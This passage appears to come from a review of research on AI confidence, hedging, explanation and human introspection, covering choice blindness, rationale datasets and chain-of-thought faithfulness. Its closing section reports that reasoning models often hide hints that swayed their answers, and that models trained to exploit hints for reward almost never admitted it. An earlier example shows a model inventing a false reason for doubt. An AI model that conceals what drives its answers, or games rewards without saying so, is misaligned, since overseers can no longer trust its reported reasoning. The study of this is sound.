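The photographs mattered more than the tone. When the AI was wrong, experts who had started with the right answer kept it 57% of the time if the photographs didn't fit the AI's answer, but only 29% of the time if they did. Photographs that fit the wrong answer made it look well supported. With written explanations, there was no significant difference.

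Photographs that don't fit the classifier's answer serve as a visible reason to doubt it. Sometimes they also showed the correct species. For example, the classifier mistook a Tennessee warbler for an orange-crowned warbler, but all three of the similar photographs showed Tennessee warblers.

People also rejected right answers because of mismatched photographs. Non-experts were 49% accurate when the photographs matched the AI's answer and 37% when they didn't. But the researchers had chosen the birds so that mismatches were equally common with right and wrong answers. In ordinary use, mismatches would probably be more common with wrong answers, so being cautious about them would help more.

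When asked afterwards, 31 participants said the use of confident wording should depend on the AI's confidence, and another 17 said it should depend on how clear the picture was. One of the 17 mentioned "weird lighting or harder angles". Participants in *Help Me Help the AI* (2022), which also used bird identification, liked seeing a confidence score, but seven asked for the numbers in the explanations to be easier to understand.

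Spitzer, Morrison and colleagues (2025), in *Imperfections of XAI*, reported further results from what appear to be the same 136 people, since the group sizes and test scores are identical. They again found that non-experts' willingness to accept good advice depended more on whether the explanation was right. They left out tone and added cognitive style, a questionnaire measure of whether someone prefers information in words or pictures. People with a verbal style were 63.5% accurate when the AI's written explanations were right and 51.0% accurate when they were wrong, the largest drop of any group.

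The paper's accuracy figures for the verbal group are inconsistent. It reports 60.7% for experts and 50% for non-experts, but the average it gives for the whole group is higher than both, which is impossible. The researchers also tested 18 hypotheses, so some positive results could be due to chance. It is plausible that people who rely on words lose most when the words are wrong, but these results are a weak basis for giving different people different explanations.

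### When knowing the confidence helps

An earlier experiment found that people do respond to confidence when it is given as an accurate number. In *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020) asked 72 online workers to judge from census records whether people earned more than $50,000 a year. Half the workers saw how many times out of ten the model was right about similar people.

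Participants who saw the model's confidence relied on the model more when that confidence was above 80%. Without the number, reliance hardly varied with the model's confidence. But seeing the number did not make final decisions more accurate. On their own, participants were right 65% of the time, compared with 75% for the model, and they did no better than the model even on the cases where its confidence was low, which were hard for people too. Knowing that the model's answer was doubtful therefore helped little, because participants had no better answer to replace it with.

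In a second experiment, Zhang and colleagues replaced the number with a bar chart showing how much each attribute contributed to the prediction. The chart had no significant effect on reliance or accuracy. Only nine people saw it, so this is weak evidence, but many larger experiments have since found that such explanations add little.

Research on pairs of people suggests when shared confidence should improve decisions. In *Optimally Interacting Minds* (2010), Bahrami and colleagues had two people judge which of two brief displays contained a faint target. When they disagreed, they talked and settled on a joint answer. Pairs of similar ability did better together than their better member did alone, while very unequal pairs did worse. The results fitted a model in which the more confident person's answer wins each disagreement. If s₁ and s₂ measure how sensitive each person is to the target,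 the pair's sensitivity is:

s = (s₁ + s₂) / √2

Two people who each have a sensitivity of 1 reach 1.41 together. If one has 1 and the other 0.3, the pair reaches only 0.92, because the pair sometimes follows the weaker observer, who feels surer. The formula also assumes that the two people's errors are independent. This assumption fits Zhang and colleagues' experiment badly, because the same cases were difficult for both the people and the model.

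### What readers make of "I'm not sure"

Chatbots mostly express confidence in words. In *I'm Not Sure, But*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) gave 404 people eight yes-or-no medical questions and let them use any sources they liked. Most of them also saw answers from a fictional AI search engine, which answered half of the questions correctly. In two groups, half of the AI's answers, chosen at random, began with a hedge, either first-person ("I'm not sure, but...") or impersonal ("It's not clear, but...").

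| Group | Gave the AI's answer | Correct | Willingness to use the AI, out of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 58.4% | 74.2% | |
| AI without hedges | 80.9% | 63.9% | 3.25 |
| AI with impersonal hedges | 77.6% | 67.9% | 3.36 |
| AI with first-person hedges | 74.8% | 72.8% | 2.91 |

First-person hedges significantly reduced agreement with the AI and improved accuracy compared with unhedged answers, while impersonal hedges did not. Kim and colleagues conclude that the precise wording matters, but their evidence is mixed. The two kinds of hedge did not differ significantly in agreement or accuracy, though people were less willing to use the AI with first-person hedges. Within each group, the impersonal hedge had the clearer effect on the answers it introduced, reducing agreement from 85% to 71%. The first-person hedge reduced it from 80% to 73%, which was not significant.

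The hedges improved accuracy because they made people rely less on an AI that was wrong half the time. Hedges were no more common on wrong answers than on right ones, so they didn't help people tell which answers to reject. People in the first-person group did their own internet search for 34% of the hedged answers and 23% of the others, but they still did no better than people who never saw the AI. If the AI had been right 95% of the time, random hedges would probably have wasted people's time and led them to get some questions wrong.

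The participants' own confidence was also a poor guide to their accuracy. People who saw the AI's answers without hedges were ten points less accurate than people without the AI, but they were just as confident in their final answers (4.30 out of 5, compared with 4.22).

Microsoft's *Linguistic uncertainty expressions*, a page of design guidance based on this experiment, suggests first-person hedges and warns that measures against over-reliance can backfire. Its examples include "I am 60% confident that…", although the experiment didn't test numerical statements of confidence.

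Readers can also react very differently to similar phrases. In *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), people relied on 4% of answers that began with "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 52% of those with "I'm pretty sure it's" and 84% of those with "I'm pretty confident it's". Few speakers would intend such a large difference between the last two. The percentages are multiples of four, which suggests about 25 responses for each phrase, so chance may account for some of the gap. Even so, a designer would be wise to use only a few phrases and test how readers interpret each one.

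### Matching the words to the model's confidence

Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, tested hedges that do carry information. They first measured how well people could judge a model's answers from its ordinary explanations alone, by having participants estimate the chance that each answer was right. For multiple-choice questions, they measured the model's confidence as the probability it gave to its chosen answer. For short answers, they asked the model whether its answer was true and used the probability it gave to "true".

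| Model | AUC of the model's confidence | AUC of people's estimates |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.75 | 0.59 |
| PaLM 2 | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| GPT-4o | 0.78 | 0.59 |

The models' probabilities therefore contained useful information that was missing from the explanations. People's estimates were also less well calibrated, and people generally overestimated the models' accuracy on the multiple-choice questions. Longer explanations made people more confident but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

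The researchers then had the models rewrite their explanations to express low, medium or high confidence. They showed these to new participants regardless of the model's actual confidence, and afterwards selected the cases where stated and actual confidence matched. In those cases, people's estimates were better calibrated and discriminated better. This probably understates how much accurate hedges could help, because no participant had the chance to learn from a system whose hedges were consistently reliable.

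However, people's own answers to the multiple-choice questions did not become more accurate. They usually knew too little about the subject to improve on the model's answers, much like the people judging incomes.

These models are now old, but *Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?* (2025) still warns of overconfidence, particularly when a prompt casts the model as an expert. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) argues that good calibration doesn't solve the separate problem of discrimination. In its example, a model with a well-calibrated confidence score is wrong 25% of the time. To cut its errors to 5% by withholding doubtful answers, it would also have to withhold more than half of its right answers.

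The paper also cites a method called semantic entropy, which asks a model the same question several times and measures how much the meaning of its answers varies. Its average AUC was 0.79 across 30 combinations of model and task. That figure dates from 2024, so newer models may do better. It also evaluates a computed score rather than the model's wording, so a model with a good result could still write "definitely" every time. The paper reports that most frontier models rarely decline to answer and so make many factual errors, which means they are evidently not making full use of whatever signs of doubt they have.

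### Giving a true reason for doubt

A system would do better to base its hedges on its measured accuracy, or simply to give that accuracy as a number, than to copy people's hedges. People hedge more or less depending on their task and their listener, and their confidence is often wrong. A model trained on their sentences would learn where people tend to write "might", which may not be where the model tends to fail.

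Giving a reason is worth copying, because the reader can check the reason or act on it. But asking a language model for one isn't enough. Steyvers and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 about two carts that collide and stick together, and it correctly answered that they then have the same velocity. When the researchers told it to mention that it wasn't sure, it produced a reason to fit the instruction, writing that the carts might not be moving in the same direction, which is impossible if they are stuck together.

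Some true reasons are easy to compute. For example, a bird classifier can report that the most similar photographs in its training data show a different species from the one it named, and its developers can measure how often it is wrong when that happens.

The shadow on the roof is harder, since "I'm less certain because of the shadow" could mean two things. The first is that the shadow reduced the network's confidence. To test this, the system could lighten the shadow and run the network again. If the probability of major damage rises from 0.62 to 0.88, but lightening a nearby patch of bare ground instead leaves it at 0.62, the shadow is probably responsible.

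It could also mean that shadows make the network's assessments less reliable. To establish that, the developers would need records of earlier assessments that inspectors had checked, because editing the image can't show it. The records might show, for example, that the network was right about 90% of clear roofs and 65% of shaded ones. The developers would also have to compare similar buildings, since shaded roofs may be more common in dense streets, where roofs are hard to assess anyway.

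A network may be as confident about shaded roofs as about clear ones but wrong far more often about the shaded ones. Lightening the shadow would then not change the network's confidence, even though the shadow is a good reason to doubt the answer. With the inspectors' records, the system could still report that a shadow covers half of the roof and that its assessments of such roofs are right about 65% of the time.

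## Whether people's stated reasons are their real ones

A person who says a shadow made her unsure about a roof may be wrong about the cause. Developers can test whether the shadow affects a network by lightening it in the image and running the network again, but a person who has already judged the roof can't see it afresh, so her reason is harder to check. Psychologists have instead tested people's reasons by changing a detail for some participants and seeing whether they mention it in their explanations, or by secretly swapping what someone chose and seeing whether they defend the replacement as their own choice.

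### Choosing between identical stockings

*Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) describes a survey in which 52 passers-by judged which of four pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. The pairs were identical, but people chose the one on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and almost everyone denied its influence when asked directly. Nisbett and Wilson suggest that people cited whatever seemed a sensible reason for liking stockings, such as the knit or weave, but these were the same in every pair and so can't explain the preference.

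In another experiment, 81 students memorised pairs of words such as "ocean-moon" and later had to name a detergent. Pairs like this raised the share of students who gave the expected word (here "Tide") from 10% to 20%. The students almost never mentioned the pairs, and gave reasons such as "My mother uses Tide". But about half of those who gave an expected word would have done so anyway, so for some of them the stated reason may have been the real one. Nisbett and Wilson accept that the influences they studied may often have been only part of the cause.

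Nisbett and Wilson argue that people explain a choice by judging what would plausibly have caused it, without consulting any memory of how they made it. If so, an outsider should be able to guess the reasons equally well. Nisbett and Nancy Bellows tested this with a job application in which they varied five details, such as whether the applicant was attractive or had spilled coffee on the interviewer's desk. Participants rated the applicant and reported how each detail had affected their ratings. Outsiders who never saw the application guessed how each detail would affect such ratings.

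| Rating | Correlation of participants' reports with the true effects | Correlation of participants' reports with outsiders' guesses |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | 0.94 | 0.99 |
| Liking | −0.31 | 0.89 |
| Sympathy | 0.14 | 0.84 |
| Flexibility | 0.11 | 0.77 |

Participants correctly reported what had affected their ratings of intelligence, but outsiders' guesses were just as accurate (0.98). Nisbett and Wilson therefore propose counting a correct report as evidence of self-knowledge only if it is more accurate than an outsider's guess.

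The correlations are weaker evidence than they look, because each apparently compares only five pairs of averages. The "true effects" are differences between groups, but each participant read only one version of the application and could know only her own reaction to it. Critics who reanalysed the data found clear evidence that people had some access to their reasons. Nisbett and Wilson also deliberately chose situations in which they expected people to be wrong, so their results can't show how often the reasons people give in everyday life are wrong.

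*Telling Just What We Know* (2025), a philosophical critique, argues that psychologists have confused the causes of a decision with the process of deciding. A shopper might accurately describe feeling each pair and settling on the last without knowing why the last one appealed to her. This is a reasonable defence of introspection, but it doesn't help much with explanation. Someone who asks why a house was labelled "destroyed" usually wants to know what caused the label, and the shopper couldn't say what caused her choice.

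### Defending a choice they did not make

Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, used a card trick to test individual explanations. They showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. After some choices, the experimenter handed people the photograph they had chosen and asked for their reasons. Three times per person, he used sleight of hand to give them the other photograph instead.

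Participants noticed only 13% of the 354 swaps at the time, and no more than 26% even when the researchers included every swap identified afterwards. People noticed more swaps when they had unlimited time to choose, but not when the two faces were less alike. Johansson and colleagues call the effect choice blindness. Among the participants who had noticed nothing, 84% said they would have spotted such a swap.

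Some of the reasons people gave for swapped choices must have been invented. One man who had chosen a blonde woman was shown a dark-haired woman instead, and said he had chosen her for her dark hair. Other reasons fitted only the original choice, such as praise for a smile when the woman in the swapped photograph looked solemn. On average, people explained swapped choices with as much confidence, detail and emotion as real ones. Johansson and colleagues raise the possibility that ordinary reasons are mostly invented too. The similarity doesn't prove this, since a true reason and an invented one can sound the same. But it does mean that a confident, detailed explanation is no more likely to be true than a hesitant, vague one.

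Later experiments found the effect with other materials, though its size varied greatly. The same team repeated the experiment with new pairs of faces in *How something can be said about telling more than we can know* (Johansson, Hall and colleagues, 2006), and participants detected 27.5% of the swaps. Hall et al. (2010) swapped jams and teas in *Magic at the Marketplace*, and people detected no more than a third of the swaps overall, and no more than half even when the flavours were as different as cinnamon-apple and bitter grapefruit. In *Memory impairment is not sufficient for choice blindness to occur*, participants detected 40.5% of changes to their own ratings. Children choosing toys did better than most adults, immediately noticing between 51% and 63% of the swaps in *Self-Relevance Does Not Moderate Choice Blindness in Adolescents and Children*.

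In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) had fifty people read pairs of AI answers online and choose the better one, a task that AI developers use to collect training data. In 200 cases, the next page showed the rejected answer as the participant's choice and asked them to justify it. Participants failed to report 91% of these swaps. One had chosen an answer that connected Lucifer's title "morning star" with the planet Venus. The page then showed an answer that called Lucifer itself a planet, and the participant praised it as "specific and accurate".

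### Noticing the swap and saying nothing

People may notice that their choice has been swapped without mentioning it. In *Restoring sight in choice blindness*, Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues (2025) asked 41 people to choose the more beautiful of two colour photographs. Eight times, the computer then showed the other photograph for five seconds before participants explained their choice. Afterwards, the researchers told participants about the swaps and asked which photographs had been wrong. They repeated the experiment with 23 people and black-and-white photographs of faces, which were closer to the original materials.

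The table compares the results with those of the 2005 study and of *Warnings to Counter Choice Blindness for Identification Decisions*, in which researchers changed people's decisions about whom they had identified.

| What the researchers swapped | Reported at once | Reported at once or afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Faces, with a card trick | 13% | up to 26% |
| Identification decisions | 18.9% | 60.9% |
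| Colour photographs on a screen | 56.4% | 92.1% |
| Faces on a screen | 59.8% | 71.7% |

With the colour photographs, participants later identified 83% of the swaps they hadn't mentioned at the time. Their pupils also widened, as pupils do with surprise, when a swapped photograph appeared, whether or not they said anything. Nine of the ten people who never objected during the experiment explained that they had thought the wrong pictures were part of it.

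With faces, participants later identified only 29% of the swaps they hadn't mentioned. Their pupils still widened at the swaps they didn't identify, so they may have noticed and then forgotten, or reacted without realising why. Grassi and colleagues conclude that much of what looks like choice blindness is reluctance to speak up. Their evidence is strong for memorable photographs but much weaker for faces. Their experiments used no conjuring and gave people more chances to become suspicious, which may be why participants objected much more often than those in the 2005 study.

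*Social cues for experimenter incompetence influence choice blindness* (Marchant, Navarrete and colleagues, 2025) provides some support for the idea that people are reluctant to report a mismatch. Across three experiments, people were more likely to report one when the experimenter seemed unreliable. They may have found it easier to blame the experimenter than to doubt themselves, or they may have felt less awkward complaining.

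If people notice the swap, they remember their choices better than the original results suggested, but their explanations are no more reliable, because a researcher who collected them would still record reasons for choices the participants did not make. Eight of the ten people who never objected said they had given reasons for choosing the picture in front of them. Another participant said "Huh? I did not choose that", and then explained the choice anyway.

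### When people can report their reasons

The psychologists Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon gave the best-known reply to Nisbett and Wilson in the 1980s. They argued that the accuracy of a report depends on what the person was attending to and when the researcher asks. People can accurately report the thoughts they are attending to if they say them aloud as they work, or recall them immediately after a short task. They may have to infer an answer if the researcher asks about something they never attended to or asks why they did something, and the question about the stockings does both.

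By this standard, the people who thought aloud while judging emotions in a voice gave better evidence of how they judged than the people who justified a damage assessment in writing. But people thinking aloud can report only what reaches their attention, so someone who recognises a face at once may have nothing to report except the name.

Petitmengin, Remillieux and colleagues (2013), in *A gap in Nisbett and Wilson's findings*, tested whether better questions help. They repeated the card trick with 30 people, but before one of the three swapped photographs was turned face up, an interviewer spent up to 45 minutes helping the participant recall the choice. The interviewer asked things like which part of a face the participant had looked at first and what had happened next, but never "why". Participants detected 80% of the swaps after such an interview and 33% without one. After the interview,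 they also described what they had done ("I look at her globally, then I zoom on the mouth"), whereas without it they mentioned features such as a smile.

The interviewer knew which photographs had been swapped and could have encouraged people to notice the swaps, although Petitmengin and colleagues checked the transcripts for hints about the faces. A larger problem is that people can detect a swap just by remembering which face they chose. Half an hour spent recalling the face should help them do that, even if their account of why they chose it is wrong.

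*Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* (Morris, Carlson and colleagues, 2025) provides stronger evidence because it compares people's reports with their actual choices. Participants made 100 choices, each between two homes that differed in nine attributes, such as size, kitchen quality and traffic. A statistical model estimated how much weight each person had given to each attribute, and participants then reported the weights they thought they had used. The average correlation between reported and estimated weights was 0.80 in one study and 0.86 in another. For choices between real films, it was 0.57.

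About half of the participants in the studies of homes had relied on a single attribute, which is easy to report, but the correlations were still 0.75 and 0.82 when those participants were excluded. Participants were also more accurate than observers who had seen all their choices, so they passed the test that Nisbett and Wilson had proposed. People can evidently know a good deal about how they make some decisions. But these participants were given a list of named attributes and only had to say how much each one mattered, whereas someone explaining a photograph must first work out which features to name.

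### Experts who cannot say how they know

The philosopher Michael Polanyi wrote that "we can know more than we can tell", meaning that people can have a skill without being able to describe it. A standard example is the professional who sorts day-old chicks by sex at a glance. In 1987, Irving Biederman and Margaret Shiffrar tested how well this skill can be described. They showed novices photographs of chicks, then told them where to look and which simple difference in shape to look for. The novices improved from slightly above chance to about the level of professionals judging the same photographs. A skill that experts struggle to explain may therefore still have a simple explanation, though someone may have to study the task to find it.

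Karla Evans and colleagues (2013) showed radiologists mammograms for between a quarter of a second and two seconds. The radiologists told normal images from abnormal ones better than chance, but did no better than chance at marking where the abnormality was. Their accuracy was well below what they would achieve with time to search, so this first impression is only part of a diagnosis. Still, a radiologist who begins an explanation with "This blob" may be pointing to something she found after something else had made her suspicious. People's gaze similarly differed between naming a picture and explaining it.

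Describing something can also interfere with recognising it later, an effect called verbal overshadowing. In an experiment that Jonathan Schooler and Tanya Engstler-Schooler published in 1990, people watched a video of a bank robbery. Those who then wrote a description of the robber were about 25 percentage points less likely to pick him out of a line-up than those who did an unrelated task.

Many laboratories jointly repeated the experiment in 2014. The effect was 4 percentage points when people described the robber straight after the video, but 16 points when they waited 20 minutes and described him just before the line-up. The effect is therefore real, but smaller than first reported. It also concerns memory for a face that is no longer visible, so it is weak evidence that describing a satellite image would harm a judgement made with the image still on the screen. In Petitmengin's experiment,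 a long conversation about a face seemed to help people recognise it, perhaps because the interviewer kept asking them to picture it again.

### Reasons as a way to persuade

The cognitive scientists Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber argue that people give reasons mainly to justify themselves and to persuade others. If so, it is normal to find a good reason after making a decision, and it matters little whether that reason caused the decision. They also expect people to be lazy and biased when they produce reasons, but demanding when they evaluate someone else's.

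Mercier tested this in 2016 with Emmanuel Trouche and two members of the choice-blindness team, Johansson and Hall. Participants solved reasoning problems and wrote arguments for their answers. Later they evaluated arguments presented as other people's, one of which was their own. In two experiments, 56% and 58% of those who did not recognize it rejected their own argument. They were more likely to reject it if their answer had been wrong, so they were not simply being contrary.

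The main rival is the older view that reasoning helps the person doing it by correcting intuitions and improving decisions. Mercier and Sperber object that if reasoning were for correcting one's own mistakes, people should not be so prone to use it to find support for what they already believe. Supporters of the older view can reply that people plan, calculate and catch their own errors without an audience, and that reasoning may still be useful for this even if it is imperfect. The accurate self-reports about choosing homes fit the older view, since knowing what one values helps with the next choice.

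The two sides disagree largely about which purpose is the main one, and both can accept that an audience affects the reasons people give. This matters for the explanations of satellite images because the researchers had asked participants to convince others. The participants therefore had good reason to choose the evidence that would seem most convincing, even if they had based their own judgments on something else.

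### Testing the reasons before copying them

Stated reasons can be good evidence of how people judge when people weigh a few named attributes, and poor evidence when they respond to something they didn't notice or couldn't name. Most of the judgements that explainable AI researchers study, such as recognising damage or disease in an image, seem closer to the second kind.

Researchers could test people's stated reasons by changing the image. If many people say they labelled a house "damaged" because of the surrounding floodwater, researchers could show the original image to 100 new people and a version without the water to another 100. If 80 people call the house damaged in the original and 78 do in the edited version, the water hardly mattered, even though people cited it. If only 30 do so without the water, it probably did matter. Following Nisbett and Bellows, researchers could also ask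 people who have read only a description of the task which features would matter. If these outsiders predict the effects as well as the explainers report them, the explanations are no extra evidence of how people made the judgement.

This check is especially important when a person explains a label they have already been shown. The dermatologists who chose signs of melanoma knew the correct diagnosis, and Wu's participants readily justified an answer they had rejected. Explanations collected this way may show only which reasons suit the label, and a machine trained on them could learn to give reasons that suit its own labels.

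People's explanations don't necessarily show what listeners find useful either, because speakers can misjudge their listeners. Contrast was the most common strategy in explanations of damage, but it had no significant effect on readers' accuracy. Sentences modelled on radiologists' reports led doctors to rely too heavily on an AI. The radiologists' much longer explanations for students do show what experienced doctors think a beginner needs, which is a sensible place to start, but no students were present, so the explanations don't show whether students would benefit.

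Listeners' answers about what helped them are stated reasons too, so asking them is not enough. In one experiment that Nisbett and Wilson describe, students read a passage from a novel in which a baby drowns. Some versions included a description of the baby's messy crib, and 86% of the students who read it said it had increased the emotional impact. Students who read the passage without it reported the same impact. To find out whether a contrast or a causal story helps, researchers should likewise leave it out for some readers and compare how well the two groups make decisions.

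## Machines trained to give reasons the way people do

People often explain a choice without knowing what caused it, and listeners mostly accept these explanations. In *Rationalization*, Ehsan, Harrison and colleagues (2017) took this as a reason to let machines do the same. They trained a network to explain a program's play in a computer game as a human player might, whether or not the explanations described how the program chose its moves.

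### From game positions to sentences

The game was *Frogger*, in which a frog has to cross a busy road and then jump from log to log across a river. Twelve people played it while thinking aloud and then matched their remarks to their moves, which produced 225 pairs. The researchers used these pairs to write rules that could generate a similar remark for any situation, so they would know which kind of remark was right for each move.

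The network's input was the board before the move, the move itself and the board afterwards. Software wrote each board as a string of symbols that gave the frog's position and the layout of the obstacles. The network then translated the symbols into a sentence, much as translation software turns French into English. For example, when the frog is directly below a car and moves right, to a square with a clear path ahead, players tend to talk about avoiding cars, so the network learns to produce a sentence about that.

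The network produced the right kind of sentence 69% to 80% of the time, depending on the number of obstacles on the board. Always choosing the most common kind would have been right 17% to 20% of the time. A sentence counted as right if it fitted the rules based on the players' remarks, so the test did not involve the program's own decisions.

Fifty-three people then watched three robots fetch food in a disguised version of the game. The robots made identical moves, but one gave the generated reasons, one only announced its moves ("I will move right") and one displayed utility values, which are numbers rating how good a move is. People were significantly more satisfied with the robot that gave reasons, and one participant wrote that it "felt like a friend rather than a robot". They ranked the robot that displayed utility values last, but its account may have been the most faithful, since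 many game-playing programs choose moves by comparing such numbers. The comparison favoured the generated sentences, because neither of the other robots gave a reason in words.

In a larger study, *Automated Rationale Generation*, Ehsan, Tambwekar and colleagues (2019) collected more than 2,000 explained moves from 60 players and trained the network on the players' own words. One version of the network received only the seven-by-seven area around the frog, and another received the whole board. For the same move to the right, the first version's explanation mentioned cars in front and to the left. The second version's explanation was that the frog wanted "to be more centered" and have more time to react.

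A group of 128 people rated both versions well above remarks picked at random from the players' explanations, but below the best human explanations. When another 65 people compared the two versions, most preferred the one with the whole board. It gave 48 of them more confidence in the agent, while 15 chose the other version on that question.

The researchers mention that a program can learn to play the game well from a limited area around the frog. The explanations people preferred could therefore cite cars and logs that such a program never took into account. The network was also explaining moves made by human players, not by a program. Even so, its sentences also scored higher than the random ones when people rated whether the explanation "helped me understand why the agent behaved as it did".

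Ehsan and colleagues acknowledge that such sentences don't literally reveal how a system works, and that users who need more accurate explanations may also need other tools.

### What people highlight and what a classifier needs

When the input is text, people can mark their reasons directly on it. *ERASER* (DeYoung, Jain and colleagues, 2019) brought together seven datasets in which people had highlighted the words or sentences that support a label, such as the phrases that make a film review positive. These highlights are one form of rationale. In the six datasets where the researchers measured agreement between annotators, it ranged from 0.62 to 0.85, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance.

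They also proposed two tests of whether a rationale r matters to a model's prediction. If m(x) is the probability the model gives its chosen label for the whole text x, then:

comprehensiveness = m(x) − m(x without r)

sufficiency = m(x) − m(r alone)

Suppose a model gives a review a 0.90 probability of being positive. The probability falls to 0.30 without the highlighted words and to 0.85 with only those words. Comprehensiveness is the first drop, 0.60, and sufficiency is the second, 0.05. High comprehensiveness and low sufficiency suggest that the model relied on the highlighted words to make its prediction.

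DeYoung and colleagues used these tests to compare LIME with attention weights, the numbers a network uses to weight different words. Attention matched people's highlights better than LIME in five of the seven datasets. But in all seven, removing the words LIME ranked highest reduced the model's confidence more than removing the words attention ranked highest, though the difference was tiny in two. Anyone who chose the method that better matched human highlights would usually have picked the less faithful one.

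Human highlights don't always pass these tests either. *Evaluating and Characterizing Human Rationales* (Carton, Rathore and Tan, 2020) applied the tests to human highlights from six datasets. In one example, a model had to check a claim about when the album *No Way Out* was released. The annotator hadn't highlighted the album's title, and the model's confidence fell by 0.995 when it received only the highlighted words. In another example, an annotator highlighted one insult in an abusive comment but missed a second, so removing the highlighted insult reduced the model's confidence by only 0.001.

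Sometimes the model was at fault. In one pair of sentences, a man sits on a couch and a man is lying on it. A person can see the contradiction from the words "sits" and "laying" alone, but the model's confidence collapsed when it received only those words. A low score can therefore mean that the person left something out or that the model never learned the connection.

Some labels, such as "no personal attack", leave people with nothing to highlight, so the correct rationale is blank. A model that answers "no attack" by default will be just as confident when it receives a blank text, which makes the blank rationale look perfectly sufficient. Carton and colleagues correct for this by using the model's output for a blank text as the baseline. Suppose the probability of "no attack" is 0.99 for a whole comment, 0.95 for a blank text and 0.97 for the highlighted words. The highlights recover half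 of the difference between the blank text and the whole comment, so they score 0.5.

Highlights can still contain useful evidence. In four of the six datasets, the model RoBERTa was more accurate with only the highlighted text than with the full text, in at least one of two versions of the test. But it was also given human highlights for the test examples, and nobody would have those for a new text. Getting a model to learn from highlights and then work without them is harder. Carton, Kanoria and Tan (2021) call the idea "elusive in practice" in *What to Learn, and How*. Their methods improved accuracy by 3% on a reading-comprehension dataset.

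In *Learning from Sufficient Rationales*, Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens (2025) trained four models, penalizing them when their attention differed from people's highlights. This sometimes helped a model classify texts on unfamiliar topics, but the results varied with the task and the model. Highlights with good sufficiency scores were no more likely than others to improve accuracy. *Do Human Rationales Improve Machine Explanations?* (2019) found that people rated a system's explanations more highly when it had been trained on highlights, which is evidence of plausibility but little evidence of faithfulness.

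### Reasons in people's own words

*e-SNLI* (Camburu, Rocktäschel and colleagues, 2018) collected written explanations for about 570,000 pairs of sentences. For each pair, a model has to decide whether the second sentence follows from the first (entailment), conflicts with it (contradiction) or does neither (neutral). In one neutral pair, the first sentence describes a woman standing behind a child on a swing, and the second calls them mother and daughter. The explanation was "Child does not imply daughter and woman does not imply mother."

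The crowdworkers received the correct label, highlighted the important words and then wrote an explanation that used at least half of them. About 11% of the explanations were little more than templates, such as saying that one whole sentence implies the other, so the researchers had people write new ones. In a sample of 1,000 explanations, the final error rate was 9.6%, but nearly 20% for entailment, where people often just repeated the second sentence.

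Camburu and colleagues trained two kinds of system on these explanations. One predicted the label and then generated a reason for it. The other generated a reason first, and a separate network chose the label from that reason alone.

| | Labels correct | Explanations correct |
|---|---|---|
| Label first | 84.0% | 34.7% |
| Explanation first (best version) | 81.7% | 64.3% |

The explanation-first system resembles a concept-bottleneck model because it must predict the label from the explanation alone. The researchers say this gives more reason to trust that a correct label was reached for the right reasons. But a network given only people's explanations, without the original sentences, could identify the label 97% of the time, probably in part because phrases such as "does not imply" indicate the label. The first network's phrasing could therefore convey a label already determined before the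 explanation was written, much like concept leakage. Correct labels were also more common than correct explanations, so the second network must sometimes have produced the right label from a faulty or incomplete explanation.

The dataset also provides a good argument for asking models to explain their answers. A network given only the second sentence of each pair chose the right label for 66 of 100 examples by relying on words that hint at the label. A similar network produced a correct explanation for only about seven of the 100. Bad explanations can reveal a shortcut that the accuracy score doesn't, but a person has to read them.

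### Tasks that people cannot explain well

Tan (2021), in *On the Diversity and Limits of Human Explanations*, objects that researchers call very different things "explanations". For the claim that *No Way Out* came out in 1997, one person might highlight the two relevant sentences. Tan calls this evidence, and notes that it doesn't explain how those sentences support the claim. Another might write that "It" in the second sentence refers to the album, and that the date is its release date. This is a proximal mechanism, a partial account of how the text leads to the label. A third kind, a procedure, is a rule that a programmer could use directly, such as looking for "and his wife" between two names to find married couples.

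The wording of the instructions given to annotators matters too. One team asked people to highlight the most important words that would persuade someone to see a film, while another asked for all the words that reflect the reviewer's opinion. A model trained on the first set of highlights could do badly on the second just because it had learned to leave out less important words.

Tan also separates emulation tasks, where a model learns to reproduce people's judgements, from discovery tasks, where the answer comes from the outside world. Deciding whether one sentence follows from another is an emulation task, and people's reasons can come close to what makes an answer correct. Predicting which online posts will become popular is a discovery task, and people may have little idea what makes a post popular. Classifying a house by a published damage scale is closer to emulation, while diagnosing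 melanoma is closer to discovery, because a tumour is malignant or benign regardless of the signs a dermatologist cites.

A correct prediction doesn't guarantee a good explanation. Most drivers know that a car will start when they turn the key, but few can explain why. Tan accepts that incomplete explanations can be useful, but asks researchers to find out what is missing before using them as training data or correct answers. The same caution applies to language models, since Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2025) found in *Rationales Are Not Silver Bullets* that training them on rationales sometimes made them more reliable and sometimes made them perform worse.

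### Testing a language model's stated reasons

Language models learn from enormous amounts of human writing, so their explanations sound human without a special dataset. Many also write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Researchers can test whether this apparent record of how the model reached its answer leaves out something important.

The usual test resembles the experiment with identical stockings, where position influenced people's choices but nobody mentioned it. A researcher first asks a multiple-choice question and records the answer. She then asks it again with a hint that points to a wrong option, such as a remark that a professor believes the answer is B. If the model switches to B, the hint probably influenced it, and she checks whether the reasoning acknowledges this:

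faithfulness rate = influenced answers that acknowledge the hint / all influenced answers

If a hint changes 50 answers and the reasoning acknowledges it in 35 of them, the rate is 70%.

Anthropic's *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025) used six kinds of hint. Young's *Lie to Me* (2026) reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hints that influenced it only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time. When further training led models to exploit hints to earn rewards, they mentioned doing so in less than 2% of cases.

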